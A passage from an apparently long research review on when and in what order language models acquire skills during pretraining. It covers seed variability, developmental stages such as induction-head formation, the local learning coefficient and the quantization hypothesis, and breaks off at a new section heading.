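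The researchers repeated this for 26 composites, after dropping tasks whose curves stayed almost flat. Across the nine models, average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, and average error from 7 to 20 percentage points. For OLMo 2 7B, the prediction had an R² of 0.99 for translating French words into English and writing them in capitals, but only 0.51 when translating from English to French.

R² in this study is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures how closely their shapes match, regardless of height. A prediction that was exactly half the true accuracy at every checkpoint would have an R² of 1. In a second test, the researchers predicted composites from simple tasks alone. These predictions still matched the curves' shape fairly well but matched their height poorly. The error rose in all nine models, from an average of 10.5 percentage points to 24. R²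 fell only from an average of 0.75 to 0.69, and it rose in Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B.

Liu and colleagues call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that the way models learn composite tasks has a common feature that is missing when they learn the component tasks. One plausible reason is that carrying out two operations in a row is itself difficult. A model might translate well and capitalise well but often leave out one when asked for both, and then the curves for the simple tasks would be too high to predict the curve for the composite.

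Near-duplicate tasks may also explain part of the difference. When all tasks are available, the method can predict French to English in capitals from Spanish to English in capitals, which needs almost the same skills. It can also predict plurals in small letters from ordinary plurals, which Wang showed to be the same task in the released data. Restricting the method to simple tasks removes the tasks most similar to many composites. The paper does not compare its predictions with a simpler method, such as using the average curve of the other composites. Since most of these curves rise during training, even that average might have a fairly high R².

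The method reconstructs the missing curve for a held-out task from the model's scores on the other tasks at each checkpoint. It also needs prompts from the held-out task that the model has answered correctly, so someone must already have a model that can do the task at least some of the time. A developer partway through a training run therefore could not use the method in this form to predict when the model will gain a skill it still lacks.

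### Skills outside the test suite

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could use their tasks to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. That would require knowing when in training each skill typically appears, as well as a stable order, and the timing varies between models. Changing the training can also shift the timing. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million parameters briefly on formal logic. On 17 tasks from the same suite, it reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model without that phase.

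The suite also covers a narrow range of abilities. The researchers kept the tasks simple enough for a model with 1 billion parameters to solve eventually, and nearly all the answers are a single word, number or letter. No task requires a model to write a working program, use tools, or pursue a goal over many steps while correcting its own mistakes. Those skills may depend on post-training.

The suite also doesn't test specialist knowledge in fields such as chemistry, medicine or computer security, where a model may need to know facts that are rare in its training data and be able to combine them. Its factual questions concern capitals and currencies, and its vocabulary tests use words such as "handicraft" and "mumble". Few expert tasks divide as clearly as the composite task of translating a word and then capitalising it, whose two parts are both common in ordinary text.

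The study also stops at one trillion tokens, about a quarter of the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Models continue to improve slowly after that point. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which documents an open model for mathematics and web search, tracks 54 checkpoints up to 4.19 trillion tokens. Over the last 1.7 trillion tokens, the model's score rose by 2.6 percentage points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and by 2.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A skill that first appears that late would count as never learned in the study by Liu and colleagues.

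## Whether the order repeats across seeds, sizes and architectures

Two training runs can resemble each other in four ways. They can learn skills in the same order, reach each skill at the same time, finish with the same scores, and give the same answers to individual questions. Suppose one run learns plurals after 10 billion tokens and translation after 50 billion, while another learns them in the same order but needs 20 billion and 200 billion. If both runs answer 60 of an exam's 100 questions correctly, they may have as few as 20 correct answers in common.

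The average correlation of 0.81 between public models measures only the order of learning, and it is based on one run of each model. Researchers who repeat a run with new seeds find that final scores and the broad order of learning stay similar, but timing and individual answers vary much more.

### Order

The widest comparison is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), which compared the single-word predictions of 1,418 language model checkpoints with those of n-gram models. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, based on how often such sequences occur in a corpus. A 1-gram model uses only each word's frequency, while a 5-gram model also uses the four previous words. The checkpoints came from Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-2, and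 18 small models trained for the study. Six of the 18 were transformers, the usual design for language models, and 12 were Mamba and RWKV models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

In every model, the predictions came to resemble those of a 1-gram model first, then a 2-gram model, and so on up to a 5-gram model. Three simple measures (a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words) explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. This share peaks briefly early in training, when models rely mostly on word frequency, then falls but stays at half or more. Almost any learner would probably go from 1-grams to 5-grams in this order, because a single word occurs far more often than any five-word phrase containing it. The result is therefore weak evidence about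 whether every run learns, for example, arithmetic before translation.

Billa tested the order in which models learn skills by training models of six sizes with three seeds each. The point at which a model learned the harder exercises (addition, remainders and multiplication) typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds. With every seed, the models still learned the easier exercises, such as copying and sorting, first. All the exercises were equally common in the training data, so frequency cannot explain this order.

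The order among the hard exercises is less consistent. In Billa's main results, the smallest model learned to add three-digit numbers at step 7,500 and to find remainders for divisors such as 17 and 23 at step 16,000. The largest model learned remainders first, at step 5,800, and addition at step 13,000. This reversal may be due partly to chance and not only to size, because in a separate experiment a baseline model of the smallest size also learned remainders before addition, which it learned at step 19,500.

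*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* includes an experiment in which all the skills are equally hard. Small transformers had to compute 16 output bits, each depending on three of the 16 input bits. They learned the rule for each output bit suddenly, in an order that varied with the seed. The seed can apparently affect which skill comes first when skills are about equally hard, but it has not reversed the order of skills that differ greatly in difficulty, such as copying and multiplication.

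Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, studied order in much finer detail by tracking a model's loss on a million individual tokens. They trained the 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with new initial weights and newly shuffled text. They counted a token as learned when its smoothed loss was halfway between the level for random guessing and its lowest value. The times at which tokens were learned had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. Word frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation in these times, so much of the agreement is simply because every run learned common words first.

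The halfway point is also a relative threshold, and it produces false early dates, as such thresholds tend to do. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were among both the earliest learned and the least predictable from the preceding words. For 96% of them, the model never improved on random guessing by more than 5%.

Chang and colleagues' learning curves give stronger evidence of a shared sequence. The loss on a particular token often jumped or dropped at about the same point in all five runs. Each run used a different order of training text, so the passages a model had just been trained on can't explain these changes. The researchers infer that a model can make some changes only after it has reached a certain state, which may include having learned something else.

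### Timing

The largest public set of repeated runs is PolyPythias, which has ten runs at each of five model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues found the turning points described earlier in nearly all 50 runs, near step 1,000 for accuracy and step 10,000 for grammar. They scored checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and then every 10,000 steps, so these timings are approximate and may differ between runs by several thousand steps.

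They also used statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread, to divide each run into stages. In the 160-million-parameter model, the first stage change came at step 2,000 in every run. In the 410-million-parameter model, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of about 22,600 steps, even after they excluded two faulty runs. So timing that is very regular at one model size may be irregular at the next.

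The step at which a model learns a particular skill also varies between runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used the PolyPythias checkpoints to find when each run could first complete a repeated sequence of numbers. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to do this, but at different steps. Some smaller models never learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The test used a single prompt, and the step also varied between prompts for the same task, so a test with more prompts would probably show less variation between runs.

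The timing of phases in one family of models doesn't carry over to another. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later. The models trained on GPT-2's type of data generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though they read about 0.5 million tokens per step compared with Pythia's 2 million, so neither step counts nor token counts from Pythia would have predicted when they entered each phase.

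Within one training recipe, loss may be a better measure of progress. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models with 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters and removed 90% of the training signal for answering a check. Without that signal, a model's loss on all other positions had to fall by a further 0.29 to 0.49 before it escaped check equally well. This extra amount changed by at most 0.03 for each tenfold increase in size. Seeds still made a difference in larger models. When they removed 70% of the signal for the capitals of countries in two language models with 7 billion parameters, the resulting setbacks differed between the two seeds by about as much as a 50% probability differs from a 58% one.

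### Final scores and individual answers

Final scores are usually similar across seeds. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions, the runs averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Small tests give noisier scores, so some of that larger spread probably comes from the test rather than from real differences in skill.

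An average over several tests can hide differences between runs on a single test. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of the standard recipe had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the same recipe's scores spanned 1.6 points.

Two of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low scores, while the other 48 runs in the suite stayed close to the average for their size. The weights of those two runs began to follow an unusual path well before their scores fell. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably from such signs, which is too late to save much compute.

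Runs with nearly equal scores can still disagree about many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two runs choose the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. On two sets of school science questions, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If the runs use four answer options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of the questions. Equal scores alone would produce far less agreement. Two runs that each get half the questions right, with unrelated successes and errors, would agree on only a third of them, for a kappa of 0.11.

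Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers at that stage, not because they briefly shared more knowledge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in the probabilities that five runs of each PolyPythias model gave to the next token. The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they all learned how common each word is. They moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and then slowly became more alike again. Their loss fell throughout, so all the runs were improving even while they moved apart.

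Runs of larger models converged again faster, and runs of the smallest hardly did so at all. On rare tokens, the runs' predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, because untrained models all give nearly equal probability to every token. If this pattern also holds for larger models, two runs of the same recipe would differ most on specialist vocabulary.

Michaelov and colleagues also found that, from step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of their transformer, Mamba and RWKV models had correlations of at least 0.93. This can be consistent with this divergence, since a correlation can be high simply because all the models give common words high probabilities and rare words low ones. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models can rank words in the same way, and so have a correlation near 1, while differing greatly in confidence. They used a measure that also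 counts these differences.

### Skills that only some runs learn

When a skill is near the limit of what a model can learn, the model may learn it with some seeds but not others. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased further, the share of successful runs rose gradually, so a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump from failure to success.

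The researchers found the same split in a real language model, the version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero while the other scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the level of random guessing or higher. The version with 1.5 billion parameters already did so with 10% exam questions. The lower group failed because it did not give answers in the required format, so the split mainly shows that learning the format can depend on the seed, and is weaker evidence about knowledge of the exam subjects.

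A grammar experiment shows that training runs can also learn different rules from the same data. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On new sentences that distinguished the two, most of the 80 models with six layers followed the correct rule every time, but some never did. Scores for models with three layers clustered around 70% because these models had not learned either rule consistently.

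In both the Qwen and grammar experiments, the runs still split into two groups when the researchers used a graded score, so all-or-nothing marking did not create the split. But the training losses of 80 runs formed one smooth cluster, so a developer could not have detected the two groups from the loss alone.

### What this means for a single expensive run

Developers rarely train a very large model more than once, so they usually see only one of the possible results. If 30% of runs with a given recipe learn a particular skill, a single trial run has a 70% chance of not learning it. Even if ten trial runs all lack the skill, up to 26% of runs could still learn it, at the 95% confidence level. Larger models also succeed more often, so the full-size run might learn a skill that was absent from every small trial.

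Chance can also change the order in a particular run. A model may happen to learn the harder of two skills but not the easier one, even though the usual order holds in most other runs.

The evidence from repeated runs stops far below the size of the strongest models:

| Study | Largest model with repeated runs | Runs per recipe | What the runs compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 124 million parameters | 5 | dates for individual tokens |
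| Billa | 151 million | 3 | dates for 24 exercises |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 410 million | 10 | scores, answers and broad phases |
| Marosi and Antal | 7 billion | 2 | the effect of withholding data |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | benchmark scores |

*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for most of its models, which have up to 3.1 billion parameters, and describes repeating runs across seeds as uncommon at this scale. One of its 1.3-billion-parameter runs failed to converge, so failed runs are not limited to very small models.

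The larger studies also provide less evidence about order. Liu and colleagues ranked a wide range of language skills by acquisition time in single runs of different models, but none of the larger studies in the table does this for repeated runs. The PolyPythias checkpoints could be used for this, but models that small would probably fail many of the tasks. Madaan and colleagues' ten runs were still near chance on the standard version of MMLU when training stopped at 210 billion tokens. A single run of a model with 13 billion parameters improved suddenly on that test at about 800 billion tokens. These runs don't show how much the timing of that jump would vary with the seed.

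Even those ten runs were small by current standards. The open model K2-V2 has ten times as many parameters and trained on about 57 times as many tokens, so its training took roughly 570 times as much computation.

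## Stages of development inside the network

Chang and colleagues inferred that some changes can't happen until a model has reached a certain state. If so, it should be possible to find such states inside the network. Researchers who have looked for them describe training as a series of developmental stages, which are periods when the network's structure changes in one characteristic way. For instance, two parts of the network might begin to work together during a stage.

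The order of skills, unlike the stages inside the network, is based on when test scores change. Several skills may depend on one structure and so appear in the same stage, and a structure may be forming for some time before any score changes. If so, chance could easily decide which of two skills in the same stage appears first, but would be much less likely to reverse the order of skills from different stages.

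### Induction heads

The best-studied case is the formation of induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. If token A was followed by token B and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so B's position contains information about A. When A recurs, the induction head in the later layer uses this information to attend to B's position and make B more likely.

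*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The tokenizer splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". After the circuit forms, the model predicts these pieces better when the name has already appeared once.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, or how much a model gains from earlier text, in 34 models. They calculated how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. According to Kendiukhov, this gain rose abruptly in every model with more than one layer, from under 0.15 to about 0.4, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. With a gain of 0.4, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and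 the overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a stronger test from the same study. Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the attention calculation, so that a single layer could carry out the whole operation. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the change earlier in training.

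This kind of in-context learning is narrower than the ability to pick up a task from solved examples. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some induction heads later turn into heads that carry function vectors, and that these eventually contribute the most when a model learns from examples. They also cite a controlled experiment in which many heads gradually became induction-like, and their combined effect was a sharp change in behaviour. A stage can therefore look abrupt in the model's behaviour even though no single part of the network changed abruptly.

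Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small models on generated text, controlling how often tokens recurred and how reliably the same token followed each recurrence as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed as long as the same token followed at least 30% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, however common recurrences were. Networks trained on ordinary language develop induction heads because copying from earlier text helps them predict the next token.

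### The local learning coefficient

Researchers had to know what to look for to find induction heads, but they can use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide training into stages without that knowledge. The LLC measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, the coefficient is low and the model is simple in that sense.

Take a model with a single weight w whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the weights that keep it below 0.0001 span a range of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, they span 0.2. As the permitted loss shrinks towards zero, the range shrinks more slowly in the second case. The general formula describes the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum:

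V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, and c and m are constants for that minimum. The coefficient is 1/2 when the loss is w², 1/4 when it is w⁴, and 0 when the weight has no effect. If the loss is a sum of squares of d weights, the coefficient is d/2, so doubling it gives something like a count of the parameters in effective use.

Nobody can compute this volume for a real network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling:

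λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

The estimation starts from a checkpoint's weights w* and takes many small steps that combine the gradient of the loss, random noise and a pull back towards w*. E[ℓ(w)] is the average loss over these steps, n is the number of samples and β sets how strongly the loss guides the steps. If the steps raise the loss only a little, the estimate is low. For a language model with only about 3 million parameters, estimates for all the checkpoints took around 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

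The reason to expect stages comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. Bayesian learning spreads probability over all possible weight settings and updates it as data arrive. It favours roughly the region with the lowest nℓ + λ log n, where n is the number of samples, ℓ is the loss and λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. This favours a simple solution while data are few and a more complex one with lower loss later. If the complex solution's loss is lower by 0.01 and its coefficient is higher by 10, the switch happens suddenly at about 9,100 samples, where 0.01n overtakes 10 log n. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy. They plot the estimated coefficient against the logarithm of training time and place a boundary between stages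 wherever the curve is momentarily flat.

### Stages in two small transformers

They applied this to two models. One was a two-layer language model without the feed-forward layers that most transformers have. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, had to predict the next output after receiving pairs of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule. The rule changed with every prompt, so the model could do well only by working it out from the examples.

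| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predicts each token from the one before it |
| Language | 900–6,500 | uses token positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads develop |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | after 17,000 | none found |
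| Regression | 0–1,000 | learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | copes less well with unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | the same decline continues, and many internal scaling weights fall to zero |
| Regression | after 320,000 | none found |

The early boundaries match changes in behaviour well. At the end of the language model's first stage, its predictions came closest to those of a table of token pairs, and information about token positions began to affect its loss, after making almost no difference before. Later boundaries are harder to interpret. A single circuit forms over two stages of the language model, and a single decline in robustness spans two stages of the regression model. The final stage of each model has no known meaning.

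The team also looked for behavioural changes after using the coefficient to locate the boundaries. With enough measurements, some change will fall near almost any boundary. The first four stages of the language model appeared with all five random seeds, which partly answers this objection. Late training was less regular, and the last stage split further in three of the five runs.

The estimates are noisy at that point. More fundamentally, the theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training isn't at one. The estimates are still stable when the pull back to the starting weights is strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. The stage boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the threshold for counting a curve as flat.

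Still, the coefficient picks up changes that simpler measures miss. In the regression model, only two of the four stage boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, and standard measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one. The coefficient also fell in some stages, including the one in which the language model's previous-token heads developed. Current theories of training do not explain why the network became simpler by this measure while it was forming a new circuit. Barez and colleagues describe later work that estimates the coefficient for one attention head at a time. Heads with similar functions had similar curves, and the method revealed a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences. These results so far come only from toy models.

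### Changes that the average loss hides

A method called POLCA starts from the loss on individual examples. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that an example may depend on several skills, so that even its own loss curve can blur several sudden gains together. They therefore split each change in an example's loss among directions in which the weights moved. For an example x and a direction b, the share is approximately

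⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩

To estimate how much movement along a direction b changed an example's loss between two checkpoints, the method multiplies the slope of that example's loss along b by the distance the weights θ moved along b. If the slope is −2 and the weights moved by 0.01, the loss fell by 0.02 along this direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. It uses the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply at successive points in training. For each direction, it adds up each example's loss changes over time, then groups examples whose resulting curves look alike.

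Researchers tested POLCA on a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position (units, tens and so on) but did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1. These digits made up 51% of the purest group, compared with 97% of the purest group found with POLCA. About 36% of POLCA's groups, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves, had their sharpest acceleration after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat.

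POLCA forms separate groups for every direction, which gives it many chances to produce one pure group, so the 97% somewhat overstates how well it works. The result is still more convincing than the one for English, because carrying is a real component of addition that the researchers could label independently of the method. In the English experiment, which used a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final descriptions partly by reading the examples nearest the centre of each group. The ordinary loss on these groups stayed smooth, so a sudden gain along one direction does not necessarily mean that the model's abilities suddenly improved.

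The method requires closely spaced checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment), and most public checkpoint series are far too sparse for it. It also requires curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

### Tracking features across checkpoints

Larger models are within reach of another technique, which follows features. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that responds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. The difficulty is that a feature may point in a different direction at each checkpoint. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, dealt with this by training a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes many checkpoints at once:

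â_θ(x) = W_θ f(x) + b_θ

All checkpoints share one list of feature strengths f(x) for each token x, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Each checkpoint θ has its own matrix W_θ and offset b_θ, which convert the list into an approximation â_θ(x) of that checkpoint's activations. If a feature's column in W_θ has a length near zero, the feature hardly exists at that checkpoint. Tracking this length across checkpoints shows when the feature forms and fades.

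Ge and colleagues studied 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000, and feature directions from before that point were almost unrelated to those after it. Ge and colleagues call the first period a statistical phase and the later one a feature phase. In the statistical phase, the model's predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, which fits the sequence of n-gram phases that Michaelov and colleagues found.

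Within the feature phase, simpler features tended to come first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's choice of verb, so the model uses them.

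The overall tendency is weak, though. A language model's complexity ratings for 100 features had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Both networks come from the Pythia family, so the turning point may come at a different point in training in other families.

Features can keep changing after test scores have settled, so a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that development has stopped. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that features in language models that first detected particular word fragments came to detect whole categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy had levelled off.

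### From neighbouring words to sentence structure

It is hard to say exactly what a model trained on natural text has yet to learn at a given stage. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this problem by training on sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as a hidden symbol that expands into two or three others, which expand in turn, through three levels. The model sees only the finished sentence without its last token, which it must predict. A single sentence structure allows about 10¹⁶ different sentences, too many for the model to memorise.

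The best way to solve such a task is the inside-outside algorithm. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of the sentence. The outside pass works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to eliminate stretches that fit a rule only by accident.

The transformers' loss fell in steps. At first they used the last two visible tokens to predict the missing one, but could not yet distinguish a real group of three from tokens that only happened to look like one. Parley calculated from the grammar that the loss should stay at about 1.21 until the models could make this distinction, then fall to about 0.69. The measured curves flattened near these values. The loss fell further when the models began to use higher levels of the grammar, and linear probes could read the relevant hidden symbols from the network at the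 stages that required them. In the early stages, only the first few layers mattered. By the end, the first half of the network had built up the hidden structure and the second half used it to refine the prediction.

The grammar makes deeper relations harder to detect in the data, so it partly determines the order in which the model learns them. The experiment is useful because the calculated losses identify each stage without searching for a matching behaviour. The calculations give the loss at each stage but not when the stage ends. How much data each stage needs is still an open question for this grammar.

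### Predicting a stage in advance

Some structures form before the abilities that depend on them. In the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the heads that later made up the induction circuit began to connect in the second stage, before induction was measurable in the model's output or attention. Barez and colleagues describe a fill-in-the-blank model in which attention to grammatical relations developed before scores on a grammar test rose. Suppressing that attention delayed the rise. In nearly all such cases, however, researchers identified the structure in a finished model and traced it back through the checkpoints. According to the same survey, nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

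The nearest thing to an advance prediction is a formula for the training step U at which induction heads begin to form. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to runs that differed in batch size B (the number of sequences per step) and context size C (the number of tokens per sequence):

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Developers know both quantities before training starts. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the batch size means the stage arrives after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. The timing did not differ significantly across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and repeated runs with three seeds agreed closely.

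Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but the runs differed enormously in tokens per step, and over so wide a range the prediction for a single run can be well off even when the correlation is that high. The correlation also measures how well the formula fits completed runs, not how well it forecasts new ones. The timing depends on what is measured, too. The formula predicts when a score for attention heads first rises, but most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues tracked in Pythia appeared at least 9,000 steps later. Researchers can only use this kind of formula for a structure they have already found and measured in many earlier runs.

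## Frequency as an explanation: the quantization hypothesis

The quantization hypothesis aims to explain the order in which models learn all skills, whereas the formula for induction heads covers a single structure. It attributes this order to one property of the training data, how often each skill helps to predict the next token. If the hypothesis holds, a developer could use the corpus to estimate, before training, which skills a model will learn early and which late.

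*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases the hypothesis on three assumptions. The first is that a model's knowledge consists of discrete, indivisible units, called quanta after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a small algorithm, and at any moment the model either has it or doesn't. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so extra parameters or data only let it learn more quanta in the same order. The third is that the frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law.

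### From frequencies to learning times

Number the skills from the most to the least frequently used, and suppose that each token depends on exactly one of them. The share of tokens that depend on skill k is

p_k = k^−(1+a) / Z

where a is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that lacking a skill costs the model the same extra loss, Δ, on every token that needs it. Once the model has learned the first n skills, its excess loss (the loss above the lowest level it could reach) comes entirely from the skills it still lacks:

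E(n) = Δ (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ (Δ / aZ) n^−a

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of k^−(1+a) from n to infinity, which is n^−a / a. The excess loss therefore falls as a power of the number of skills learned.

The next step is to work out how much data n skills require. If a model must see τ tokens that depend on a skill before it learns that skill, and such tokens make up a share p_k of the text, the total number of tokens it needs is

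D_k = τ / p_k ∝ k^(1+a)

After D tokens, the model has therefore learned a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+a)). Putting this into the formula for the excess loss gives

E(D) ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

Michaud and colleagues derive the effect of model size in the same way. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a model with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, and its excess loss is proportional to N^−a.

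The table works through the case a = 0.5, with the invented assumption that the most common skill takes 1 million tokens to learn.

| Skill | Frequency, compared with skill 1 | Tokens needed | Excess loss once learned, compared with skill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 million | 1 |
| 10 | 1/32 | 32 million | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1/1,000 | 1 billion | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1/32,000 | 32 billion | 0.03 |

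Learning the 100th skill takes about 32 times (10^1.5) as much data as learning the 10th, and the excess loss falls by a factor of only 3.2 between those two points.

The exponents are easy to misread because later papers define them differently. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, write the frequency of skill k as proportional to k^−α, so their α equals 1 + a. The example above has a = 0.5, or α = 1.5 in their notation, and its data exponent of one third is a/(1 + a), or (α − 1)/α.

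*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts this derivation to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should reach a lower loss for the same training effort. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to models that read the same corpus several times. Repeated passes do not create new rare skills, so model size and the amount of distinct text both limit how far down the list of skills a model can get.

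### When the harder skill comes first

The derivation does not take into account how difficult people find a skill. For example, a child can spell a short word backwards, while closing several layers of nested brackets in a computer program takes some training. Suppose that closing brackets helps to predict one token in 10,000, because the corpus contains a lot of code, and that spelling backwards helps with one token in a million. If a model needs 50,000 useful examples of either skill, it will learn to close brackets after 500 million tokens and to spell backwards after 50 billion.

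The model would learn to close brackets before it learned to reverse words even if closing brackets were much harder. If brackets needed 20 times as many examples as reversed words, the model would learn to close them after 10 billion tokens, still well before it learned reversal. It would learn both skills at the same time only if brackets needed 100 times as many examples.

One result from the public checkpoints is consistent with the quantization hypothesis. Accuracy usually stayed at zero on the composite tasks that involve reversing a word. The rarity of the skill could explain this, but so could tokenization, because tokens often span several letters, which makes spelling backwards harder for a model than for a child.

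### Frequency and usefulness

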